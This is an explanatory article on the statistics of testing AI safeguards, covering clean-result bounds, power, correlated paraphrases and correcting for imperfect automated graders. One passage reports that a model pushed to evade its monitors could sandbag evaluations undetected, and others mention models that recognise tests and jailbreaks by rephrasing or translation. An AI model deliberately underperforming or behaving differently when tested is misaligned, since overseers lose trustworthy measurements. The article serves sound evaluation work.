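# Testing AI Safety Properties When Signals Are Weak and Tests Are Short

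## What a safety test has to show

A safety test of an AI system is an experiment that helps someone decide whether to rely on the system. Testers put the system, or one of its safeguards, through a set of cases, count how often something goes wrong and compare the result with a limit. AI companies run such tests before they release a model, and invite outside organisations to run their own. Makers of medicines and nuclear control systems also have to judge from tests whether their products can be relied on, and much of the statistics used in AI safety tests comes from fields like theirs.

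Good safeguards seldom fail, so many tests end with no failures. Such a *clean result* is weaker evidence than it looks. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with its Astra model, OpenAI added a note to the report's change log that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The strength of a clean result depends on how many cases the testers ran, where the cases came from and who judged the outcomes.

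### A filter and ten working days

Suppose a company puts a filter in front of an AI model, a separate program that reads each request and blocks those that ask for dangerous help. The company will accept the filter if it lets through at most 1 in 1,000 harmful requests. An outside team has ten working days to find out whether it meets that limit.

Evaluators often get less time than they need. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with Astra before release, but SecureBio got only four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Closer access may eventually ease this time pressure. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors for a first phase of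 embedded evaluations, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

The ten days are the *test window*, the calendar time that testers have with a system before someone makes a decision. Within it the team runs *trials*. A trial is one test case, run once and scored as safe or unsafe; here it is one harmful request, sent once. The *failure rate* is the probability that one trial, drawn from a stated set of conditions, ends in the unsafe outcome. The *safety criterion* is the limit that this rate must stay below, in this case 1 in 1,000. (A filter that sits exactly on the limit counts as unsafe in what follows, which makes no practical difference and keeps the definitions simple.)

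A failure rate depends on which requests are counted. The company's limit applies to harmful requests, which may be a tiny part of everything users send, so the same filter would have a far lower failure rate measured over all requests. The test also has to specify what kinds of harmful requests it covers, including their languages, whether they come from amateurs or experts, and whether they are plainly worded or disguised. Statisticians call the stated population of inputs and conditions the *reference distribution*, and a failure rate is meaningless without one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper on tests in which people or programs play the attacker, argues that a harm rate is not a property of the model at all. It also depends on how testers try to draw out the harm, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the sampling, and a change in any of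 these changes the rate even when the model stays the same.

A *grader* must also decide how each trial ended. The grader may be a person but is often a program or another AI model. Even the filter example requires judgement, because knowing whether a request got through is not always enough to tell whether the filter failed. Disguising a request may remove its dangerous content, in which case letting it through is not a failure. A filter that also checks the model's answers may cut one off after the useful part has already been sent.

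### Unsafe until the evidence says otherwise

The team starts from the hypothesis that the filter is unsafe, meaning that its true failure rate is at or above the limit. It then asks whether the results would be very surprising if the hypothesis were true. If so, the team rejects the hypothesis and accepts the filter. Otherwise, the filter does not pass.

The starting hypothesis determines the result when evidence is missing. If a team spends its ten days on paperwork and runs no trials, it will observe no failures. A team that started from "the filter is safe" and looked for evidence against it would then pass the filter. A team that started from "the filter is unsafe" would have no evidence to reject that hypothesis, so the filter would stay uncertified. Five trials provide only slightly more evidence than none, and starting from "unsafe" correctly leaves the filter uncertified in that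 case too. This doesn't prove the filter is unsafe, because it may be excellent and the test too small to show it.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, applies this rule to one of its own checks, which measured how often an evaluation procedure reported a signal where none existed. The procedure made no such errors in 20 components. The protocol then calculates the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with that result, which is about 14 percent at 95 percent confidence. The procedure passed because this was below the 20 percent tolerance fixed beforehand. With a tolerance of 10 percent, the same result would not have passed.

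*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a guide to writing safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), describes a scenario in which an organisation accepts a system because its estimated risk score of 0.18, based on testing and field data, is below the organisation's threshold of 0.25. This comparison needs a confidence bound, because a system whose true score is above 0.25 can easily produce an estimate of 0.18 in a small sample. The guide lists confidence bounds elsewhere among the uses of statistical reasoning, but the scenario doesn't include one.

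Papers on these tests differ in their starting hypothesis, usually written H0. Kaur's H0 is that the risk is acceptable. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) tests two starting hypotheses at once. The model's hypothesis is that it has no failure mode, meaning no kind of case on which its performance drops below a target. The auditor's hypothesis is that the auditor has a way of choosing cases that will uncover such a failure mode. To show that the model has a failure mode, the auditor has to reject the model's hypothesis. Clearing the model requires rejecting the auditor's hypothesis, and even that clears it only if the auditor was capable of finding failures. The calculations work the same way whichever hypothesis is labelled H0, but a reader comparing papers should check which one has the label.

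### Two errors

The team can make two kinds of error. *False certification* is accepting a mechanism whose true failure rate is at or above the limit. The other error is rejecting a mechanism that meets the criterion. *Power* is the probability that a mechanism meeting the criterion passes the test, so this second error is rare when power is high.

A safety test has to certify safe systems as well as avoid false certification. A test that rejects everything never certifies falsely, but it is useless. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports an extreme case. Its criteria allowed false assurance in at most 5 percent of cases and required certificates for at least 80 percent of clean cases. Both rates were zero because the procedure never certified anything.

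Milder versions of the problem also do harm. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a certification scheme for regulators based on Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that limits how far an observed average is likely to be from the true one. Because the formula relies on few assumptions, it can put the upper limit on the failure rate far above the true value. Developers may then retrain or abandon models that were safe enough but could not be certified. The paper also acknowledges the opposite error, since there is always some chance, which it calls α, that the true failure rate exceeds the certified limit. Strictly, α is the maximum share of unsafe mechanisms submitted for testing that will pass. The share of *certified* mechanisms that are unsafe also depends on how many unsafe ones were submitted.

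With a fixed number of trials, a stricter test certifies fewer unsafe models but has less power to certify safe ones. Kaur derives the required strength of evidence from how much worse it is to deploy an unsafe model than to delay a safe one unnecessarily, and from how likely the model seemed to be unsafe before the test. If a missed failure would be catastrophic, a clean result must be stronger evidence of safety before anyone acts on it.

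Power also depends on the mechanism's true failure rate. A filter that lets through 1 in 1,100 harmful requests meets the criterion, but almost no test of practical size could distinguish it from one that doesn't. A filter that lets through 1 in 100,000 should pass easily. A statement of power is therefore incomplete without the failure rate it assumes.

### Noise and bias

Two teams that test the same filter with different random samples of requests will often count different numbers of failures. This random variation is called *noise*, and its effect on the estimated failure rate shrinks as trials accumulate. *Bias* pushes the results in the same direction every time, so more trials don't reduce it. If a team writes all its requests in plain English while real attackers use ciphers and role-play, a hundred thousand trials will give a very precise failure rate for plain English without measuring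 the rate for real attacks.

Bias is also harder to notice, because nothing in the results looks wrong. On September 22, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, after finding that it had misconfigured the earlier evaluations. Repeating those runs with the same faulty configuration would have produced consistent but wrong scores.

Testers sometimes bias a test on purpose. OpenAI built one set of prompts around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. Such a set is useful for comparing two models, since both face the same hard cases, but it does not measure how often either model fails in ordinary use.

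Graders introduce both kinds of error. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. The guidance doesn't cover tests of safeguards, but its advice matters more for them, because when real failures are rare, even occasional grading mistakes can outnumber them.

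### Weak signals and short tests

A signal is weak when a safe system and an unsafe one would produce much the same results. The standard measure of signal strength is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of a result if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. When the ratio is close to one, the result hardly favours either hypothesis.

The most common cause of a weak signal is that failures are rare. A few hundred trials will probably show no failures whether a filter lets through 1 in 1,000 harmful requests or 1 in 2,000. AI models can also give a safe answer to a prompt today and an unsafe answer to the same prompt tomorrow. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) treats each response as one random draw from the many that the model might have given, so a prompt that produces no failures in a few runs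 may still have some probability of failing.

Even where failures are common, the signal can be weak when a test compares two systems that are close in safety. On one set of tests with harmful images and text, Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor in the hate category. OpenAI reports that the drop is not statistically significant, which means noise alone could plausibly have produced it, though the drop may still be real. Comparing two systems this way takes far more data than checking one system against a limit. In one of Kaur's examples, detecting that a harm rate has halved takes more than ten times as many prompts per model as ruling out the original rate.

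A grader can also fail to recognise failures that occur during a test. OpenAI describes conversations about violence and self-harm in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, so a grader who scores messages one at a time would miss it. The model may also obscure the evidence. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. Extra trials help with rare failures and small differences, but they do little for failures the grader cannot recognise. Those require a better grader or better information about what happened.

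"Short" also has more than one meaning. It can mean that a test contains few trials. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), models that answered each prompt at most three times earned similarly high safety scores. Their failures were concentrated in a small group of unstable prompts, which a tester could easily miss. More runs would have helped, and a team with enough computers can fit many into ten days.

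A test is also short when little time passes within each trial. Some failures may take time to appear, because an agent that works for weeks accumulates files, instructions and small mistakes that are absent from a ten-minute conversation. OpenAI now sells always-on agents powered by Astra. A team with ten working days could run thousands of copies of such an agent in parallel, but it could not directly observe how the agent behaves in its third month.

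### From the test to use

A team tests a filter to predict how it will behave afterwards. Kaur sets out three requirements for any such prediction: enough trials, representative conditions, and results that generalise beyond the cases tested.

A safety test needs enough trials to separate the signal from noise. Of the test's requirements, this is the one that formulas can be used to calculate, and the easiest to meet by spending more money.

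Test conditions are representative when the test requests resemble those the filter will receive in use. Kaur compared two well-known collections of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Kaur acknowledges that the queries came from ordinary users and that the test prompts might resemble real attacks much more closely. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle the question. Even without this comparison, a test that finds no failures puts no upper limit on failures in use unless someone can justify an assumption that connects the test requests to the real ones, because all of the filter's failures might lie among requests that users send constantly and the test almost never includes.

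The requirement to generalise, which is easy to confuse with representativeness, concerns *why* the mechanism passed. A filter may block a request because it detects the danger or because it has learned the wording of well-known test prompts. If it has only learned the wording, it will fail as soon as an attacker rephrases the request. Kaur cites published attacks that do little more than put a request in the past tense or translate it. Models that recognise a test and change their behaviour also leave it unclear whether a pass will generalise, and evaluators told NPR that this worries them.

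*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a statistical method for bounding the probability that the next input will expose a previously unseen failure, and for stopping the test once that probability is low enough. In its simplest form, the method assumes that every input is drawn independently from the same population. The bound therefore applies to untested inputs from that population, but not to new kinds of requests that an attacker invents outside it.

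The easiest version of the filter problem assumes away most of these troubles. The team draws each request independently from the population the filter will face, the grader never errs, the team fixes the number of trials in advance, and the filter works as well in a year as it does this week. The next section gives the number of trials that even this version needs, and each section after that adds one complication.

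## How many trials a claim about rare failures needs

### The smallest test that can pass

The simplest rule is to accept the filter only if the result is clean. If the filter's true failure rate is p, it handles one request safely with probability 1 − p, and n independent requests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A team that wants at most a 5 percent chance of false certification needs enough requests that a filter sitting exactly on the limit would seldom survive them all:

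(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Solving for n gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm. With p = 0.001, n must be at least 2,994.2, so the team must send 2,995 requests and see no failures. Filters that fail more often than the limit would be even less likely to pass, so they need no separate calculation.

For small p, n is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3 and that of 1 − p is very nearly −p. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After n clean trials, a team can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. Three hundred clean trials support a claim of 1 in 100, and 30,000 support a claim of 1 in 10,000. For 99 percent confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, so the filter would need 4,603 requests.

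Many public test sets are too small for the filter's limit. The largest of the eight that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. AdvBench has 520, so a run with no failures supports an upper limit of 0.57 percent on the failure rate, or about 1 in 174. A model that fails on 1 in 1,000 such prompts would have no failures on AdvBench 59 percent of the time.

If some trials fail, the team needs a more general formula, the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound, published in 1934. The upper bound is the failure rate at which this many failures or fewer would occur only 5 percent of the time. With no failures, it gives the same result as the calculation above. A single failure in 2,995 requests raises the bound from 0.1 percent to about 0.16 percent, so the filter does not pass.

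### What a clean test costs a good filter

Suppose the filter is twice as good as it needs to be and lets through 1 in 2,000 harmful requests. Its chance of handling 2,995 requests without a failure is 0.9995^2995, or 22 percent. Although the test rarely certifies a filter that falls short, it would reject this good one almost four times out of five. For a test of this size that allows no failures to have 80 percent power, the filter would need a failure rate of about 1 in 13,400.

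The team can fix this by sending more requests and tolerating a few failures. It picks how many failures to allow, then uses the exact binomial formula to find how many requests it needs to keep the chance of false certification at 5 percent.

| Failures allowed | Requests needed | Power if the filter fails 1 in 2,000 | Power if the filter fails 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
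| 1 | 4,742 | 31% | 92% |
| 3 | 7,752 | 46% | 99% |
| 5 | 10,511 | 57% | over 99% |
| 8 | 14,432 | 70% | over 99% |
| 12 | 19,439 | 82% | over 99% |

The test must allow at least twelve failures to give the 1-in-2,000 filter an 80 percent chance of passing (allowing eleven gives 79 percent). It then needs six and a half times as many requests as the clean test. Twelve failures in 19,439 requests is an observed rate of about 0.06 percent, so even under this more generous test, a filter passes only if its observed failure rate is well below the limit.

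The right row depends on how good the developers think their filter is. If they have reason to expect a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, then 4,742 requests with one permitted failure is enough. But they have to choose the row before testing starts. If a team plans on 2,995 requests with no failures, sees one failure and then continues to 4,742, a filter whose failure rate is exactly at the limit gets two chances to pass, and the risk of falsely certifying it is 7.6 percent. Tests that allow for checking the results along the way need a different calculation.

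If the team instead wanted to show that one filter fails half as often as another, at 0.05 percent compared with 0.1 percent, it would have to send about 37,000 requests to each filter for 80 percent power.

### How far a clean result should shift opinion

A pass at 95 percent confidence doesn't mean that the filter is 95 percent likely to be safe. To see how strongly the result favours safety, the team has to compare two specific failure rates, an unsafe one p1 and a safe one p0. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

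[(1 − p1)/(1 − p0)]^n

The unsafe rate is on top, so the smaller the ratio, the better the evidence of safety.

Kaur calculates this likelihood ratio for 520 clean trials, with p1 at 0.1 percent and p0 at 0.05 percent, and gets 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should now give the unsafe rate a 44 percent chance, a small shift even though no harmful outputs were observed. The full 2,995 clean trials lower the ratio to 0.22, which still leaves the unsafe rate an 18 percent chance. The ratio is the false-certification probability divided by the power, 5 percent over 22 percent, so passing a test with low power is weak evidence that the filter is safe. Even a perfect filter would be favoured over the unsafe rate by only 20 to 1 after 2,995 clean trials.

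Under Kaur's rule, a regulator who considers deploying an unsafe system a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one, and who starts from even odds, needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.01. If a safe system again fails half as often as an unsafe one, reaching that ratio takes 915 clean trials when the unsafe system's failure rate is 1 percent, 9,204 at 0.1 percent and 92,097 at 0.01 percent. When that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials cannot halve the odds that the system is unsafe. Measuring rates that low requires methods that estimate rare events indirectly.

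Kaur's paper, which is meant partly as a defence of safety benchmarks, finds that a test with no harmful outputs can be stronger evidence than a test with one. With 520 prompts and an unsafe rate of 1 percent, the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence, measured on a logarithmic scale. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is less surprising than it sounds because both results are evidence of safety. An unsafe model should produce about five harmful outputs and a model half as bad should produce two or three, so one harmful output favours the safer model by about 7 to 1, and none favours it by about 14 to 1. Kaur notes that a single failure can count towards safety in this way. The two results point in opposite directions, with the clean result as the stronger evidence, only when the unsafe rate is between about 0.13 and 0.27 percent. Below that range, the single failure is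 the stronger evidence.

Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint and claims no new mathematics. It builds on a 1983 article in the medical journal *JAMA* by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, who set out the rule of three for doctors reading trials in which no patient was harmed. The formulas are therefore well established, but, as Kaur says, the failure rates put into them are assumptions, because AI companies publish few reliable estimates.

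### When an attack is worth running

Fixed lists of prompts are a slow way to find rare failures. A campaign by a skilled attacker who adapts may be far more likely to break an unsafe filter than thousands of stock requests. Kaur extends the likelihood ratio to campaigns by replacing the two failure rates with q1, the probability that a whole campaign breaks the system if it is unsafe, and q0, the same probability if it is safe. A campaign counts as one trial however many requests it contains, because the attacker bases each request on the answers to earlier ones. To get a second trial, the testers have to start again with a different attacker or random seed and no shared information.

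Kaur then argues that a procedure's value as evidence depends on how well it discriminates between the hypotheses, not on how often its attacks succeed. If a campaign breaks 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of safe ones, and a system withstands it, the evidence favours safety by 9 to 1. A fixed list would need roughly 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence, if unsafe systems fail on 0.1 percent of prompts and safe ones on 0.05 percent. If the campaign also breaks 90 percent of safe systems, its result is not evidence either way.

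The argument mostly holds up, but attack success still matters when safe systems almost never break, because q0 is then close to zero and the evidence depends almost entirely on q1. In that case, an attack that breaks 90 percent of unsafe systems is much more useful than one that breaks 30 percent.

The other qualification concerns power. Kaur writes that discrimination depends on the gap between the two rates, but in the formula it depends on the ratio of the *survival* rates, 1 − q1 and 1 − q0. Suppose an attack breaks 99 percent of unsafe systems and 90 percent of safe ones. The gap is small, but surviving the attack favours safety by 10 to 1, slightly more than in Kaur's example. Only one safe system in ten would survive, though. In one of Kaur's illustrations, five campaigns each break 90 percent of unsafe systems and 85 percent of safe ones. Surviving all five favours safety by about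 7.6 to 1, but a safe system would do so about once in 13,000 attempts. So a tester choosing between attacks should calculate how often a safe system would pass as well as how strongly passing would favour safety.

Kaur states that all of these rates are invented for illustration. Real rates are difficult to measure. To estimate q1, the testers need to attack a known unsafe reference system many times. If nine of ten campaigns break it, the exact binomial lower bound on q1 is 61 percent. At that bound, with q0 still at 10 percent, surviving a campaign favours safety by only 2.3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Estimating q0 is harder still, because it requires a system already known to be safe.

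### One hundred prompts, thirty ways

Writing 2,995 different harmful requests is a lot of work, so a team might write 100 and have an AI model paraphrase each one 30 times, which gives 3,000 trials. But if the filter blocks one version of a request, it will probably block the others too, so the paraphrases add less information than new requests would.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each family and ρ (rho) is the correlation between outcomes within a family. ρ is 0 when two paraphrases of one request are no more alike in outcome than two unrelated requests, and 1 when all thirty paraphrases of a request have the same outcome. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives an effective sample size. For 30 paraphrases and a modest correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.9, so the 3,000 trials count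 for about 769 independent ones.

Kaur warns that using the effective sample size in the formula for a test with no failures gives only an approximation, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which allows each family its own failure rate. The two methods can produce quite different results. The table shows the upper limit each would put on the failure rate, at 95 percent confidence, after 3,000 trials without a failure.

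| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective trials | Limit from effective trials | Limit from beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 769 | 0.39% | 0.22% |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 194 | 1.5% | 0.75% |
| 1 | 30 | 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |

With either method, the team can't show that the filter meets its 0.1 percent limit once the trials are appreciably correlated. At ρ = 0.1, the beta-binomial model gives a filter that fails exactly 0.1 percent of the time a 26 percent chance of a run with no failures, rather than the 5 percent the team thought it was accepting.

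If nothing fails, the team cannot see whether failures cluster, so it has to estimate ρ from the failures of an earlier filter or assume a pessimistic value. Writing more original requests and fewer paraphrases is often a better use of the time.

Readers cannot always make this correction from published results. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported four prompts on which the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal. This puts the rate per prompt between 0.33 and 3.09 percent. Calculating the rate per response, which is the rate users face, requires the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, and the card does not give it. The card does say that about half the responses to one of the four prompts were harmful, which is consistent with correlation within a family.

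### A trial with nine successes

Small samples are an even bigger problem when the trial subjects are people. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help beginners do laboratory work that could be misused. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with their safety filters off. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks.

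Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference is far from statistically significant.

Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8 percent of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given the trial 90 percent power. But the tasks were far harder than the pilot tests had suggested, and far fewer people succeeded in either group. The researchers call the study underpowered and estimate that it had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

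If 6.6 percent of people succeed without AI, about 21 percent would have to succeed with it for the trial to have 80 percent power to detect the difference, given its group sizes and the one-sided exact test that the researchers used. (A common approximation gives just under 20 percent.) That is an increase of around 14 points, to more than three times the rate without AI. To detect a doubling, a new trial would need roughly 250 people in each group.

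Hong and colleagues estimate that people with AI were 0.79 times as likely to finish as people without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This null result is good evidence that these models did not triple novices' success rate under these conditions, but they may have doubled it, made no difference or lowered it. The trial started from the hypothesis that AI does not help, rather than the hypothesis that it is unsafe, so failing to reject the starting hypothesis does not show that the models are safe. The interval would support a pass if the safety criterion were that AI must not triple a novice's chances, but not if it were that AI must not double them.

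Other parts of the data suggest some benefit. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3), and the group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Those steps involve the same people, so the 21 results are far from independent. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers fitted a model that pooled the results of all five tasks. It estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Measuring partial progress was a sensible way to get more signal from the same number of people, and a future trial could make it the main measure from the start.

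The findings apply to models from mid-2025 used by novices with four hours of training. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate, since users could do better with newer models, better tools or more practice.

### Claiming that a capability is absent

AI companies often report that a model lacks some dangerous capability. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026) treat checking such a claim as the same kind of one-sided test used for the filter, with the model's success rate at the dangerous task in place of the failure rate. They applied the method to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations were too small to support the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. They also calculated that a test designed to stop early could provide the same guarantees with up to 40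 percent fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

A model is hardest to clear when its success rate is just under the threshold, for the same reason that a filter at 1 in 1,100 is hard to certify. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, similarly accepts the argument that a system is safe because it is incapable when the system's capabilities are low, but advises less confidence in it as results approach the threshold.

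Most evaluations also cover several capabilities at once, and Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give corrections for the added risk of a false claim. Suppose a team tests a filter on ten kinds of harmful request and makes a separate claim for each. If the filter's true failure rate is exactly at the limit in all ten, and each test has a 5 percent chance of producing a false claim, the chance of at least one false claim is 40 percent. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by ten, which raises the requirement from 2,995 clean trials per category to 5,296.

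The team does not need the correction if it makes only one claim, that the filter is safe in all ten categories, and makes it only when all ten tests are clean. This is because an unsafe category would still have to pass its own test. Requiring ten clean tests reduces power, however. A filter that fails on 1 in 10,000 requests in every category passes each test 74 percent of the time but passes all ten only 5 percent of the time.

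### When the limit is one in a billion

Engineers needed calculations like these long before AI companies did, and for much lower failure rates. In the United States in 2013, human drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe. By the rule of three, they would have to travel 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this.

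That figure applies only if the cars have no fatal crashes. If they do have some but are really 20 percent safer than people, it takes about 5 billion miles to have a 50 percent chance of demonstrating the improvement. An 80 percent chance takes more than 11 billion miles, which the same fleet would need some 500 years to drive. Less serious events are much easier to count, and a few million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish how the cars compare with people on deaths before they went on sale.

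Aircraft software faces even stricter limits. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a typical requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy of such a system would wait over a million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

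Such a requirement makes sense for aircraft because a fleet flies a great many hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that one failure per billion hours amounts to roughly a 10 percent chance of at least one failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They also show that, for an observer with no prior opinion about the software, t hours without a failure imply an even chance of another t hours without one. By the same reasoning, after 2,995 clean requests the filter has an even chance of handling the next 2,995 without a failure. To raise that chance to 95 percent, the team would need about 57,000 clean requests first.

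Repairing faults as they appear does not remove the need for long tests. Butler and Finelli examined a method that measures how a program's failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs, then projects the trend forward. For one experimental program, the trend implied that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that running the repaired program for a long time without failure seems to be the only way to gain confidence in it. If the team testing the filter finds a failure at request 2,000 and the company patches it, the count goes back to zero, because those 2,000 requests tested the unpatched filter.

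The filter has an advantage over an aircraft because testers can run requests quickly and in parallel. Butler and Finelli calculated that even a one-in-a-billion requirement becomes testable in 16 days if the system receives only one input a month in service and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second. AI systems are used more often than that, but at one request per second, the 2,995-request test takes 50 minutes and the 19,439-request test less than six hours, both well inside a ten-day window. Butler and Finelli also point out that checking whether an output is correct often takes much longer than producing it. If a person spent two minutes judging each of the 19,439 outcomes, they would need 81 eight-hour days.

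## Errors made by the grader and the test set-up

Large tests usually rely on a program or another AI model to grade outcomes, because grading by hand is slow. The sample sizes in the previous section assume that this grader makes no mistakes, but real graders make some. The test's set-up, including its prompts, tools, time limits and computers, can also change the result.

### What an imperfect grader reports

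Two rates describe a grader's mistakes. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real failures that the grader flags, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of safe outcomes that it flags by mistake. If the true failure rate is θ (theta), the grader correctly flags a share TPR × θ of all trials and wrongly flags a share FPR × (1 − θ). Adding the two gives the failure rate that the grader reports:

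observed rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × θ

Suppose the filter's true failure rate is 0.1 percent, and the grader has a TPR of 90 percent and an FPR of 1 percent. The measured failure rate would be about 1.09 percent, almost eleven times the true rate. In 20,000 trials, the grader would flag 18 of the 20 real failures along with about 200 safe outcomes, so about 92 percent of its flags would be wrong.

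The reported rate can also be too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. For the filter's grader, the two kinds of mistake cancel out at a true failure rate of about 9 percent. The grader overstates the failure rate below that point and understates it above. A reported rate can therefore be nearly right even when the grader is often wrong. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether AI systems recommend titles that are missing from a catalogue, the AI grader made 24 mistakes. Eight pushed the rate up and 16 pushed it down, so the reported rate was only 4 points too low.

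A grader that overstates failures leaves the test with almost no power. This grader would flag 1 percent of a perfect filter's outcomes, so the filter's chance of getting through 2,995 requests without a flag is less than one in a trillion. The team could instead count flags and raise the limit to 1.09 percent. But a filter that fails on 1 in 2,000 requests would have a flag rate of 1.04 percent, and distinguishing that from 1.09 percent with 80 percent power takes about 330,000 requests. This assumes the team knows both of the grader's error rates exactly.

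### Subtracting the grader's mistakes

Solving the formula for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, this correction recovers the true rate of 0.1 percent. In practice, the team has to estimate the grader's error rates from outcomes that people have labelled. If people label 1,000 safe outcomes and the grader wrongly flags ten of them, the estimated FPR is 1 percent, with a standard error of √(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000), or about 0.3 percentage points. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to sampling, is then about three times the failure rate the team is trying to measure. If the grader had flagged 13 of the 1,000, the corrected failure rate would be −0.24 percent. With seven flags, it would be 0.44 percent, more than four times the limit. Running the grader on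 more trials doesn't reduce this error, because it comes from the human-labelled set.

Impossible results like these occur in practice. For one dataset, *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three human-labelled examples of missing titles, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses an AI grader to find overlapping comments in reviews of scientific papers, replaces negative estimates with zero. That is reasonable for a quantity that cannot be negative, but in a safety test a reader could mistake such a zero for evidence of no failures, when it means only that the grader's false alarms have obscured any real ones.

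The correction also becomes unstable when a grader is bad at distinguishing failures from safe outcomes. The formula divides by TPR − FPR, which is small for such a grader, so the uncertainty of the corrected rate can grow sharply (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026).

### A certification test that allows for grader error

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the correction into a pass-or-fail test. First, people label a small random set of outcomes, and the grader labels the same set. Suppose the limit is 25 percent and people find 20 failures among 100 outcomes. If the grader flags 18 of those failures and 4 of the 80 safe outcomes, its estimated TPR is 90 percent and its estimated FPR is 5 percent.

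The team then works out what flag rate this grader would report for a system exactly at the limit. If L is the limit, the shifted limit is

L′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × L

which comes to 26.25 percent. Next, the grader scores a much larger set on its own, say 10,000 outcomes. Since both the flag rate and L′ are estimates, the team subtracts a margin for error and passes the system only if the flag rate is below

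c = L′ − 1.645 × √[ L′(1 − L′)/N + L² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − L)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ ]

Here N is the number of outcomes in the large set, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of failures and safe outcomes in the human-labelled set. The three terms under the root account for sampling noise in the large set, uncertainty about the TPR and uncertainty about the FPR, in that order. The multiplier 1.645 sets the risk of false certification at 5 percent. In the example the margin is 4.1 points, so the system passes if the grader flags fewer than 22.1 percent of outcomes. If the team knew the grader's error rates exactly, only the first term would remain and the cut-off would be 25.5 percent.

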